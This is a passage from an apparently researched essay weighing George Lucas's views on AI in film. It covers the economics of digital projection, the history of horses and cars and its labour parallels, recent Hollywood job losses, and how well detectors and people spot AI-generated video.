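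*Virtual Print Fee Basics* (Karagosian, 2017) reports that American agreements typically let the fees cover 80% of the cost of the equipment and ended after ten years. In 2008 the trade site Celluloid Junkie estimated the cost of installation at $80,000 in *AccessIT Signs VPF Deal With Overture Films*. The fees therefore had to cover $64,000 for each screen, which would take about 80 bookings at Bordwell's figure of about $800 a booking.

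Suppose the screen showed 15 new films a year that each earned a full fee. That would bring in $12,000 a year and cover the $64,000 in five years and four months. But the fees also had to cover interest. If the lender charged 7%, repayment would take almost seven years. A small-town cinema that kept films longer and booked only ten a year would need about twelve years, so its agreement would end before the fees had paid off the loan. (The interest rate and the numbers of bookings are assumptions. The other figures come from the sources.)

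The distributor saved money immediately. A film print cost about $1,500 and a digital copy about $300. With the $800 fee, a digital booking cost $1,100, which was $400 less than film if each booking would otherwise have needed its own print. Once the fees ended, the saving rose to $1,200.

The deal was less attractive for cinemas. They still had to pay the other 20%, or $16,000, and owners initially expected maintenance to cost up to $10,000 a year for each screen. Karagosian wrote in 2017 that digital projection had not reduced cinemas' costs. The projectors also became expensive to maintain after about ten years, and the studios had not agreed to help buy replacements.

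Waiting had again saved money, though. Karagosian put the total cost for American cinemas at about $3 billion, around half of the 2002 estimate. The studios that signed the first agreements later regretted it, because those agreements had assumed a cost of $120,000 a screen.

Lucas wanted digital projection to let young film-makers show home-made movies at their local multiplex, but that did not happen. In 2006 he asked why they couldn't, and he blamed greed. A digital copy is cheaper than a print, but many of the agreements required anyone supplying a programme over a certain length, including independent film-makers, to contribute to the cost of the projectors. These terms suited the companies that had negotiated them, and the studios kept their hold on what cinemas showed.

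### *Avatar* and the rush to convert

Cinemas still needed something new to sell, and 3D gave them that. At the American cinema owners' convention in March 2005, Lucas appeared with James Cameron, Robert Zemeckis and Robert Rodriguez to promote 3D, and Peter Jackson sent a video. The new 3D films needed digital projectors, and audiences were willing to pay $2 to $5 extra for a ticket. Cameron's *Avatar* opened in December 2009 and took $2.7 billion worldwide. In its first 47 days, more than 80% of its takings came from 3D shows.

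The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, published annual counts of digital screens. The figures for 2008 come from its *Theatrical Market Statistics 2012* (2014) and the rest from *Theatrical Market Statistics 2013* (2014), which slightly revised some earlier numbers.

| Year | US and Canada | Other countries | World | World screens with 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
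| 2008 | 5,659 | 3,133 | 8,792 | 2,536 |
| 2009 | 7,736 | 8,647 | 16,383 | 8,981 |
| 2010 | 15,483 | 19,580 | 35,063 | 22,385 |
| 2011 | 27,469 | 36,356 | 63,825 | 36,344 |
| 2012 | 35,975 | 53,367 | 89,342 | 45,546 |
| 2013 | 39,824 | 71,985 | 111,809 | 53,069 |

The number of digital screens more than doubled in the year after *Avatar*, and the film deserves some of the credit it often gets for this. In 2009 the increase in 3D screens was 85% as large as the increase in digital screens, which suggests that most cinemas converting that year did it for 3D. In 2010 it was 72% as large.

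But financing for the switch arrived at almost the same time. The three biggest American chains had agreed on fees with the studios in September 2008, just as the financial crisis made it nearly impossible to borrow. In March 2010, three months after *Avatar* opened, they finally raised $660 million to equip 14,000 screens. Conversion peaked in 2011, even though 3D takings in the United States and Canada fell that year from $2.2 billion to $1.8 billion. By then cinemas were adding only about half as many 3D screens as digital ones. So 3D probably started the rush to convert, while the loans and fees kept it going.

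By then the studios were also pressing cinemas to convert. To receive virtual print fees, a cinema had to agree to convert all its screens, and the deadline for signing most of these agreements was mid-2012. In late 2011 Twentieth Century Fox, which had distributed the prequels, told cinemas that it would stop supplying film prints by the end of 2013. In early 2012 American cinemas were converting about 20 screens a day.

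By 2013, 93% of screens in the United States and Canada were digital. The world reached that level two years later, according to the MPAA's *Theatrical Market Statistics 2015* (2016). Forecasters had predicted the pace no better than Lucas. In 2002 the research firm Screen Digest expected 10,000 digital screens by 2005, but the world still had fewer than that in 2008. The firm also expected the full switch to take up to 20 years, but most screens had switched within 13.

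For the owner of a small cinema in 2012, "there's nothing you can do about it" was close to the truth. A cinema with only film projectors would soon have had no new Hollywood films to show, because a few studios had decided to stop supplying prints. Ten years earlier, though, when the same studios were undecided and the big chains refused to buy digital projectors, cinemas had resisted Lucas's push for digital projection quite easily. They used the delay to get a common standard, a lower price and a subsidy.

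Switching to digital projection required studios to supply digital films and cinemas to buy projectors, so either could delay it. Opponents of AI don't have the same opportunity, because a director can use AI on a shot without cinemas having to buy anything. Cinemas and audiences can still refuse the finished film over its use of AI, but only if they know about it.

### What happened to film

The end of film prints hurt the makers of film stock far more than Lucas's digital cameras had. At 90 feet a minute, a print of a two-hour film is about 10,800 feet long. A wide release needed up to 4,000 prints, or 43 million feet. The whole shoot of *Attack of the Clones* recorded the equivalent of 1.2 million feet. A studio that replaced its prints with hard drives could remove more than 97% of a big film's demand for stock, even if the director still shot on film.

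Kodak, the main film supplier, filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. The collapse of its snapshot film business was a major cause, so digital cinema was not solely to blame. But film-makers now had reason to worry that Kodak would stop making motion-picture film altogether. Bordwell notes that two camera manufacturers, Panavision and Aaton, had announced in 2011 that they would stop producing 35-millimetre cameras.

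Directors who preferred film, including Nolan and Quentin Tarantino, lobbied the studios to keep it available. The major studios then agreed to keep buying film from Kodak. Lucas had spent years trying to replace film, but *Star Wars* returned to it within a few years of his selling Lucasfilm, when J.J. Abrams shot *The Force Awakens* (2015).

Nolan shot *The Odyssey* (2026) on large-format IMAX film, but most cinemas can only show the movie digitally. Productions that shoot on film also usually scan it into a computer to finish the movie. Film therefore survives as a way of shooting movies, mostly for directors with enough influence to ask for it.

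Lucas could reasonably say that this supports him. People still ride horses, but that does not show that cars failed. Still, film might well have vanished if everyone had believed it was doomed. A film factory needs a minimum volume of orders to stay open, and the studios supplied those orders because directors asked them to. The people who told Lucas they would never "do digital" kept the option of using film, though they could not stop others from using digital.

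### Nolan's case against AI

Nolan thinks that audiences will be a bigger obstacle for AI than they were for digital cinema. In remarks to the news agency AFP, quoted by Film Stories, he said that investors and technology companies were enthusiastic about something the public does not want, and that young people had come up with the phrase "AI slop". Lindsay (2026), in *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*, reports that Nolan sees proof of this resistance in the attitudes of Generation Z. Nolan also praised the practical ingenuity of two young directors, Kane Parsons and Curry Barker. He is president of the Directors Guild of America, the union that bargains with studios on directors' behalf, so he is in a position to act on his concerns about AI.

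Polls support part of Nolan's argument. In the YouGov poll that Hannan cites, more people accepted film-makers' use of AI than rejected it, but respondents were far less willing to accept generated characters and footage. His argument is therefore stronger if he means films made largely by AI. TechSpot reports that he believes young people are increasingly rejecting chatbots too, but this broader claim is hard to reconcile with how many of them use one. These polls also measure stated opinions, and people who disapprove of AI may still buy a ticket.

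Digital projection shows that a technology can take over cinemas without any public demand. Segal complained in 2002 that consumers were not driving the change, and he was right. But most audiences were indifferent to digital projection, and many probably didn't notice it, so the outcome could be different for a technology they dislike.

The nearest precedent for that is 3D, which studios promoted heavily and viewers could easily avoid. North American cinemas took $2.2 billion from 3D shows in 2010, when studios released 26 films in the format. In 2013 studios released 45, but takings were down to $1.8 billion. The share of 18-to-24-year-olds who saw a 3D film fell by eight percentage points in one year, to 42%. Bordwell thinks poor conversions of films shot in 2D had damaged 3D's reputation, a problem rather like AI "slop". Studios could not make people keep paying extra for 3D once they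 had tired of it.

Some film-makers are testing whether audiences want AI-generated films. Maheshwari (2026), in *AI Odyssey Movie Gets Trailer, Takes Aim at Christopher Nolan’s Epic*, reported on the trailer for *Odysseus: The Fall*, an AI-generated version of the story Nolan was about to release. It was one of several, according to GamesRadar+'s *As several AI versions of The Odyssey emerge*. These films support Lucas's claim that AI makes films easier to make, but their existence is little evidence of demand. If audiences ignore them, studios may stop making such films but still use AI for jobs that viewers don't see, as cinemas kept their digital projectors when 3D faded.

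## How well the comparison with horses and cars holds

Lucas's remarks about horses and cars amount to an argument that resisting a new tool is pointless because people adopt it despite its faults. The car fits that pattern of adoption well enough. Early cars broke down and needed fuel that few places sold, and Americans still bought millions of them. But many people who object to a technology only want to change how others use it, and they can succeed without getting rid of it.

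Lucas's example also helps his argument because everyone knows that cars replaced horses. A comparison with 3D films would work against him. Even someone who was certain about cars in 1900 could still have backed the wrong kind of engine. American factories made about 4,200 cars that year, of which fewer than a quarter ran on petrol and the rest on steam or electricity. Lucas made a similar mistake when he bet correctly on computer editing but chose videodiscs for it.

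It is also unclear what the horse stands for. If it is photographic film, little is at stake, and directors who want film can still get it. If it is a technique such as stop motion, people skilled in it may be able to learn its replacement. The comparison is more troubling if the horse is the worker. The man in Lucas's story owns a buggy and could presumably learn to drive, but the blacksmith who shod his horse had to find other customers, and the horse was no longer needed.

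### What happened to the horses

For most of the nineteenth century, Americans acquired both better machines and more horses. Railways replaced the stagecoach, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in their 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that farms and growing cities needed ever more horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses per person in England, and later in the United States, had held steady or risen for 600 years, so anyone who predicted their decline before 1900 was wrong.

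According to Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026), the United States had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. The population had almost halved by the 1930s, according to Longreads (2015), and by 1960 farms had only about 3 million. The 1960 figure leaves out animals kept off farms, so it slightly exaggerates the fall, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee also put the decline at nearly 88%.

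Cars were only partly responsible for the decline in working horses. Most of the horses worked on farms, where tractors replaced them, and electric trams reached cities before cars did. By 1902, 97% of American streetcar track was electric, according to Microsoft's *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job*.

A fall from 27.3 million to 3 million in 40 years averages about 5.4% a year. A horse lives for roughly 25 years, so farmers could achieve much of this decline by not breeding replacements, though they also sent many animals to slaughter. A person's working life lasts about 40 years. If an occupation shrank that fast and hired nobody, retirements would cover less than half of the fall, and the rest would have to come from people leaving mid-career.

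The people who depended on horses did better than the horses, at least on average. The number of American companies building horse-drawn carriages fell from 13,800 in 1890 to 90 in 1920. But some, such as Studebaker, switched to making cars, and cars created work in repair shops, filling stations and taxi firms. Microsoft cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that between 1910 and 1950 the car created 7.5 million American jobs and destroyed 623,000. Some of the new jobs, such as those in car lending, were hard to foresee. By 1924 buyers were paying for three-quarters of cars in instalments.

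Microsoft sells AI and has reason to tell a reassuring story, but its account covers some of the harm. Farmers had grown hay and grain for millions of horses, and losing that market contributed to a farm depression in the 1920s. In 1933 the Census Bureau called the change from horses to cars one of the main causes of the country's economic troubles. McKinsey's totals don't show whether the people who lost work got the new jobs, and a 55-year-old harness maker was unlikely to become a car-loan clerk.

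The horse had once been the new technology. New York's volunteer firemen were proud of hauling their engines by hand, and they fought the introduction of horses until the 1860s. One recalled beating a horse-drawn company in a race up a hill. The city retired its last fire horses in December 1922, while crowds cheered.

The historian Ann Norton Greene, whom Microsoft quotes, thinks the switch from horses to cars was far less inevitable than it now looks. Reformers wanted cleaner, safer and more efficient cities, and New York's 120,000 horses produced 2.5 million pounds of manure a day. Cities banned stables from some neighbourhoods and laid asphalt, which horses slipped on. Engines would surely have replaced most horses eventually, but governments and voters influenced how quickly it happened.

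### What it took to live with cars

The buggy owner in A Rabbit's Foot was right to warn about tanks, which Britain first sent into battle in 1916. The technology in Lucas's example prevailed, but it also did a great deal of harm.

Cars also killed people in peacetime, and governments responded with rules. Connecticut set speed limits for cars in 1901, and Massachusetts and Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903. In 1916 New York's highest court held that Buick could be liable for a defective wheel even though the injured owner had bought the car from a dealer. Massachusetts made insurance compulsory in 1927.

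For decades, though, federal law did little to regulate how manufacturers built cars. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and the next year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The act let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, which soon had to have seat belts.

US government statistics show that the road death rate fell by about 95%, from about 24 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.26 in 2023. The 1966 law can't account for the whole decline, because the rate fell by 77% in the 45 years before it and by another 77% in the 57 years after. Better roads and medical care helped throughout. But the rate had been rising slowly for several years before Congress acted, and it then began to fall again. Because Americans now drive much more, the number of deaths fell far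 less, from about 51,000 in 1966 to about 41,000 in 2023.

"There's nothing you can do about it" was therefore roughly true of the car's arrival but badly wrong about its effects. Lucas wants to punish illegal uses of AI, which is like fining dangerous drivers. The rules for cars went further, because the 1966 law also put duties on manufacturers so that a crash would do less damage whoever caused it.

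These rules did not help blacksmiths. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that workers who try to keep a new technology out altogether have a poor record. Its main example is the Luddites, skilled English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Most people wanted cheaper cloth, and only a small minority risked losing their trade. But the losses lasted a long time. For roughly three decades before the 1840s, British productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not.

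Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) sides with the workers and argues that they objected to who controlled the machines, not to machinery itself. It urges people to refuse "the fatalism of techno-inevitability" and to demand a say in how employers use AI. The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest, because workers may be unable to stop a technology but still influence hours, pay and working conditions. Transformer also notes that lawyers, writers and doctors have far more influence over politics and the press than the Luddites did, which could help opponents of AI.

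### Leontief's warning

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, also compared people to horses, but he meant it as a warning. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, began with a hypothetical farm that harvests 600 tonnes of grain with six horses, or 100 tonnes per horse. The farmer buys tractors and keeps one horse, and the harvest stays the same. Output per horse rises to 600 tonnes, although the horse works no harder and the farmer barely needs it. Similarly, a studio that boasts of more shots per artist could simply need fewer artists.

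He developed the comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) has reprinted. He argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle and made mental work more valuable, but that computers would replace mental work too. In principle, a machine could do the job of anyone who follows specific instructions. Workers might keep their jobs for a while by accepting lower wages, as farmers might have kept horses longer by feeding them less. But machines can keep improving, and wages can fall only so far before people can't live on them.

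Leontief also rejected the assumption that workers who lose one job will always find another. Horses that lost their work in transport and farming did not find other work. He joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. He proposed sharing the work through shorter hours, earlier retirement and longer schooling, and topping up people's incomes from public funds.

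This was a poor short-term forecast. American unemployment was close to 11% at the end of 1982 and then fell for most of the decade. That doesn't rule it out in the long term, because demand for horses was also strong for many decades before the tractor.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that technology could make human labour much less important, but they list several ways people differ from horses. People want things that only other people can provide, such as live performances and good teaching. They can own shares in the machines that replace them. The essay's example of shared ownership is Alaska's fund for oil revenue, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. People can also vote for taxes, benefits and restrictions on technology, and if all else fails they can revolt.

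These differences matter for society as a whole, but they are less comforting for an individual compositor. Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014 and that the poorest half of a population typically owns almost nothing. A laid-off artist with no shares in a studio or an AI company gains little from the legal right to buy some. Unlike horses, though, film workers can apply collective pressure through a union.

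Albrecht, an economist, argues that the horse comparison skips several steps. When AI makes a product cheaper, each unit needs less human work, but people may buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. Human labour would become worthless only if nothing anyone bought involved a person at any stage. Suppose AI took over 85% of the economy, and human work still made up at least 30% of the value of the remaining 15%. Workers would then receive at least 4.5% of all spending (0.15 × 0.30).

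The calculation is correct, but Albrecht chose the 15% and the 30% for illustration, and 4.5% would be a disaster unless the economy grew enormously. Albrecht takes seriously an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who thinks AI will keep inventing products that compete with human ones. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the soda market and now has less than a fifth because many other drinks appeared, even though plenty of people still like it. Films could lose viewers in a similar way if AI produces endless alternatives, since people have limited time in an evening.

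Albrecht also cites experiments in which people paid more for a picture if they knew that others could not buy the same one. The increase was 44% for pictures made by people and 21% for pictures made by AI. This is encouraging for painters but harder to apply to film, because studios sell the same film to millions of people, and a viewer usually can't tell who drew the background.

Leontief made one exception to his warning, for creative imagination, which he called "the only faculty that seems to be irreplaceable by machines". Lucas likewise says that a film needs someone with a story to tell. Even if they are right, this protects only some film workers. Many film jobs consist largely of carrying out somebody else's idea, which is the kind of work Leontief expected computers to take over.

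### What digital tools did to film workers

Phil Tippett came closest to being the film industry's equivalent of the horse. He was a leading stop-motion animator who had worked on the original *Star Wars* trilogy, and Spielberg had hired him to animate dinosaurs for *Jurassic Park*. When Tippett saw ILM's computer animation tests, he said he thought he was extinct. Spielberg liked the remark and put a version of it in the film.

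But Tippett stayed on the production. His team knew how a heavy animal shifts its weight, which many of the computer artists did not, and used the dinosaur input device to apply that knowledge to digital models. He shared the film's Oscar for visual effects. His studio then moved to computer animation and made the giant insects in *Starship Troopers* (1997). He later returned to stop motion for *Mad God* (2021), which he had worked on for decades.

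Tippett's story fits Bredow's argument about experienced artists and new tools, and it shows that skill can remain useful after a technique is replaced. But Tippett was famous, ran his own company, and had a director who wanted his knowledge. An assistant who had spent years learning to line up strips of film in an optical printer had less to offer a computer department.

ILM wound down its optical department in the 1990s. It kept its model shop until 2006, then sold it to a new company, Kerner, which went bankrupt in 2011. Film laboratories lost most of their business when cinemas stopped needing prints, and Deluxe and Technicolor then closed their big Los Angeles laboratories. Projectionists had little chance to adapt. Someone had to join the reels of a film print and thread it through the projector, but a digital server can run a whole day's shows from a schedule, so one manager can look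 after many screens.

Meanwhile, effects companies hired many more people than these departments lost. ILM began in 1975 with a few dozen people and now employs thousands around the world. Albrecht's argument about cheaper products explains why. If software halves the work in an effects shot and film-makers order three times as many shots, the total work rises by half.

It may be harder for AI to increase employment as digital effects did. If AI cut the work in a shot by 90%, film-makers would need ten times as many shots just to keep the same number of artists busy. Digital effects had plenty of room to grow after *Jurassic Park*, but they already filled the *Star Wars* prequels, so film-makers would have to make more films or put more work into each shot. Albrecht describes a similar pattern in textiles, where power looms made cloth so cheap that employment rose for decades and fell only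 after people had as much cloth as they wanted.

Growth did not make effects work secure either. Digital Domain, which Cameron had helped found, filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Rhythm & Hues filed in February 2013, less than two weeks before it won an Oscar for *Life of Pi*. Technicolor's effects business collapsed in 2025. Each company had its own problems, but effects companies often agreed to a fixed price and then absorbed the cost when directors changed their minds. Because artists worked on digital files, studios could also move the work to whichever country offered the best subsidy.

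Lucasfilm itself limited what some of these workers could gain from their new skills. In December 2010 the US Justice Department sued the company over an agreement with Pixar. According to the complaint, the two had agreed on three restrictions by 2005:

- Neither would approach the other's employees about a job.
- If an employee applied anyway, the company making an offer would tell the other.
- The company making the offer would not raise it if the current employer offered more.

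The department said the agreement covered digital animators and other staff and reduced competition for them. Lucasfilm settled and agreed to stop. Employees also sued a wider group of companies, and in 2017 Disney, Pixar and Lucasfilm agreed to pay $100 million to animation and effects workers. Lucas had testified that his company could not afford a bidding war for staff.

This matters for the comparison with horses because being able to change employers is one of people's main advantages over them. The rise of digital effects had made animators valuable, and animators can normally use a rival's offer to get higher pay. The agreement took away part of that advantage. So even when a technology increases demand for workers, they may benefit less than they would in an open market.

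### Film jobs since 2022

Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculates that the American film and television industry has lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of the total. That is more than 9% a year, much faster than the decline of the horse. The losses have continued this year. Manfredi (2026), in *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*, reports one bad month, though monthly figures fluctuate.

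These losses coincide with the spread of generative AI, but AI is probably not the main cause. One reason is that 2022 was an unusually good year. Hall (2026), in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*, summarises a Los Angeles County report that counted 92,454 film and television jobs in 2025, down 36.3% from the 2022 peak and 21.3% from 2019. Those percentages imply about 145,000 jobs at the peak and 117,000 in 2019. So slightly more than half of the fall undid the growth between 2019 and 2022, when streaming services were rapidly ordering new series. Nationally, they made 260 series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025.

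A second reason is that work has moved elsewhere. The number of cinema films made in Los Angeles County fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025, and the report attributes more than three-quarters of that decline to lost market share, meaning that producers filmed in other places. The move began long before generative AI. *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US* (Fuster, 2026) describes an Ernst & Young study which found that films shot at least partly in the United States accounted for 74% of the major American studios' film spending in 1999 and 42% in 2024.

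The same study found a similar fall in the share of cast and crew working on such films, from 72% to 43%, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026). For television, the share fell from 86% to 58%. Hollywood unions commissioned the study while the industry was lobbying Congress for a tax incentive, so they had a reason to emphasise work going abroad. But the county's figures also show production leaving, and the change is far too large to be explained by a selective choice of dates.

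Relocation is also only part of the explanation. Filming on location in Los Angeles fell by another 4.8% in the third quarter of 2026, despite a more generous state tax incentive. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, links this to an international fall in production spending. Some jobs have therefore disappeared instead of moving, and AI could have caused part of that loss.

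Politano observes that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing, and calls this perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence. The pattern fits, but one would expect something similar if people were watching more YouTube and TikTok and fewer studio productions, a change Politano himself mentions along with mergers and offshoring. He adds that media companies are secretive about their use of AI, partly because they fear a public backlash and partly because admitting it could weaken their copyrights. Low reported use is therefore poor evidence that AI has eliminated few jobs.

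AI seems to have played a modest role in the job losses at first, since they were already under way in 2023, when video generators were still crude and strikes by writers and actors shut down much of Hollywood. AI could account for a larger share of the recent losses, which Politano says have accelerated, but he does not estimate that share.

In January 2024 CVL Economics, a consultancy that later worked on the Los Angeles County report, surveyed 300 entertainment leaders and estimated that generative AI would disrupt about 204,000 American jobs within three years. Politano's count of more than 200,000 jobs lost in creative industries over the past four years does not confirm that forecast, although the totals are similar. A disrupted job may change without disappearing, and the two totals cover different industries. More than 70,000 of the losses Politano counts were in publishing. CVL was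 also estimating the effect of AI alone, while the losses have many causes.

Employment figures by occupation would be more informative than the county's headline total, which doesn't distinguish between occupations. If productions are leaving Los Angeles, caterers, carpenters and camera crews there should lose work along with effects artists. If AI is replacing people, storyboarding and rotoscoping jobs should fall even where filming holds steady, and in London and Vancouver as well as in California.

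## Whether AI can identify fakes and their sources

Lucas was partly right that AI can identify fakes and their sources and that humans can't. Detectors, which estimate whether AI made or altered an image, video or sound, can do very well on fakes from generators they were trained on, but they often fail on those from newer ones. In two tests, ordinary viewers did at least as well as most of the software. If a company marks its AI pictures, software can often trace them to that company. Tracing a picture to the works a model learned from is much harder, and researchers have managed it only on a small scale.

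The word "fake" is also hard to apply to films. The dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* were fake but involved no generative AI, and ILM used AI to make Harrison Ford look younger without misleading anyone about his age. A real clip with a false caption can mislead people without any AI. Detectors only assess how someone made a picture, so they can't determine whether it is misleading.

### How detectors learn

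A developer usually builds a detector like this:

1. The developer collects real clips and clips from several generators, and labels each one.
2. Software converts the clips into numbers. Some detectors examine single frames for odd textures, and others compare frames for odd changes over time.
3. A neural network turns those numbers into a score, for example from 0 for real to 1 for generated. The computer adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors.
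4. The developer picks a cut-off above which a clip counts as fake. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but misses more fakes.

The network can use any difference between the real and generated clips, including accidental ones. If all the generated clips lasted five seconds and the real ones ran longer, the network could tell them apart by length alone. *RobustSora* (2025) found that ten detection models all did worse on AI clips that lacked their generators' watermarks, which suggests that the models had partly learned to recognise the watermarks.

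Detectors struggle with new generators because a network that has learned one model's flickering textures may find nothing similar in the next model's clips. Compression also makes detection harder by removing fine detail that a detector may depend on.

### Tests on current generators

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a demanding test from 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, disasters and rocket launches. They gave nine video generators the opening frame of each clip and a written description, imitating someone who starts with a news picture and invents what happened next. The generators produced 16,056 clips. The researchers saved the real and generated clips in the same video format so that it would not reveal which were fake.

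The researchers measured seven conventional detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random generated clip a higher score than a random real one. Random guessing would score 50%. The seven had averaged 84% on earlier tests, but here their average ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the generator. When the researchers set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the generated ones, compared with the 5% that flagging clips at random would have caught.

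General-purpose AI models did slightly better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten that Liang and colleagues tested, averaged 63.4% across real and generated clips. It scored 74.5% on clips from LTX, an open model, but only 54.3% on clips from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

They also tested models that other researchers had trained specially to detect AI video. One of these, Skyra, normally receives a timestamp with each frame. On a set of particularly convincing fakes, its two versions scored 72.0% and 74.5%. With plain frame numbers instead of timestamps, both fell to 53.7%, so the timestamps, not the picture, accounted for much of Skyra's apparent skill.

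Detection got worse when the researchers simulated circulation on social media by re-encoding clips, halving their width and height, cutting the frame rate to eight frames per second and adding a news badge. The specially trained models caught 46.0% of the generated clips before these changes and 1.4% afterwards. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips reduced the share of fakes caught from 29.9% to 14.0%.

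Other tests also found weaknesses in detectors. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) tested two standard video classifiers on eleven generators it classed as closed-source, and their average AUCs were 52% and 56%. A detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) did well on generators it was trained on and reached 86% on one it was not, but its developers said it needed significant improvement on Sora, Veo and Jimeng.

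*EA-Swin* (2026) provides the best evidence for Lucas's view. Its detector was right on 98.7% of clips from generators in its training data, including Veo 3 and Sora 2, and on 97.4% of clips from unfamiliar generators. Another detector, WaveRep, scored as low as 39% on one of the unfamiliar generators. Liang and colleagues did not test EA-Swin, and it might have beaten the detectors they tested. But a high score in a developer's own paper may not hold up in other tests. ReStraV scored 98.6% in its developers' test but averaged about 56% in the test by Liang and colleagues.

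Chatbots are a poor substitute for a specialised detector. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested several on videos made with Sora. ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of the fakes, according to The Decoder, even though OpenAI made both ChatGPT and Sora. Grok identified one clip as genuine footage from "Sora News", a programme that does not exist.

### What people can spot

The A.V. Club's writer objected to "Humans can't", saying that many people were quickly learning to recognise AI fakes. Studies suggest that people do only slightly better than chance.

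*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults on 18 silent videos each, half of them AI-generated. The AI clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney and showed everyday scenes. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, or on about 11 of the 18 videos, compared with the nine expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%.

As a group, the participants predicted their scores almost perfectly, but they overestimated how they ranked against other people by nearly 13 percentile points. Those who were too sure of their judgements were also more willing to share the videos. Frequent users of generative AI and people who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident, so familiarity with AI may not protect people as well as the A.V. Club's writer hoped.

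The video company Runway ran a similar study with 1,043 people and clips from its Gen-4.5 model. On average, they judged 57.1% of the clips correctly. Runway, which benefits if people think its video looks real, reported that over 90% of them could not reliably tell its clips from real video, because only 99 people got at least 15 out of 20 right. That standard is harsh, since someone who can judge 65% of clips correctly would meet it only about a quarter of the time. If everyone had guessed, about 22 people would have met it.

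Liang and colleagues asked 20 reviewers to judge their crisis videos. The reviewers correctly labelled 60.3% of the generated clips they saw and 71.9% of the real ones. Their average of 66% was slightly above Gemini's. They recognised only 40.7% of Seedance's clips as generated. They also called real footage fake 22.8% of the time, which is a serious problem if the footage is evidence of a war crime.

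People may have more of an advantage over automated detectors when AI has changed only part of a picture, as it often does in films. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 20 clips each and averaged 75.3% accuracy, better than every automated method in the test. They spotted obvious changes of style more easily than small additions or removals.

All these people had to judge by eye. An investigator with more time can ask who filmed a clip, look for other footage of the event or visit the place. Lucas therefore seems to exaggerate how much better software is than people at identifying fakes, though only software can check millions of clips.

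### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of the fakes and 95% of the real clips. It flags 95 fakes, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 real clips, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

The general formula is:

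share of alarms that are correct = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of clips that are fake, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of real clips it wrongly flags. In the example, p is 0.01, s is 0.95 and f is 0.05. If half the clips were fake, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

EA-Swin's detector would do better, but most of its alarms would still be false. It caught 96.5% of fakes from unfamiliar generators. If that test had equal numbers of real and generated clips, the detector's overall accuracy of 97.4% implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the real ones. Among the website's 10,000 clips, it would catch 96 or 97 fakes and flag about 168 real clips, so 36% of its alarms would be correct.

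A detector with these error rates can still be useful for screening. In the 95% example, the website could send the 590 flagged clips to human reviewers and leave up the other 9,410, only five of which are fake. The website should not remove clips or punish people because of an alarm.

A festival checking films for AI footage would have the same problem. If a film had 1,500 shots and no AI, the 95% detector would wrongly flag about 75, which the director would then have to explain.

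### Watermarks and provenance records

AI companies can make their output easier to identify by adding a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself. In a simple version, software randomly divides a picture's million pixels into two equal groups, then makes one group brighter by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the other darker by 1. Nobody would see the change, but a program that knows the groups can detect it by comparing their average brightness. If brightness typically varies by about 50 from pixel to pixel, the averages would typically differ by about 0.1 in an unmarked picture and about 2 in the marked one. Because the signal covers the whole picture, it can survive a good deal of compression.

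Google DeepMind's SynthID uses neural networks to add and read a more sophisticated signal. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) reported in *SynthID-Image* that Google had used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames.

A provenance record is information attached to a file. The main system, Content Credentials, follows a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that makes a picture records which tool made it and how, and adds a short code calculated from the file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. The software then signs the record with a secret key. Other software can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed.

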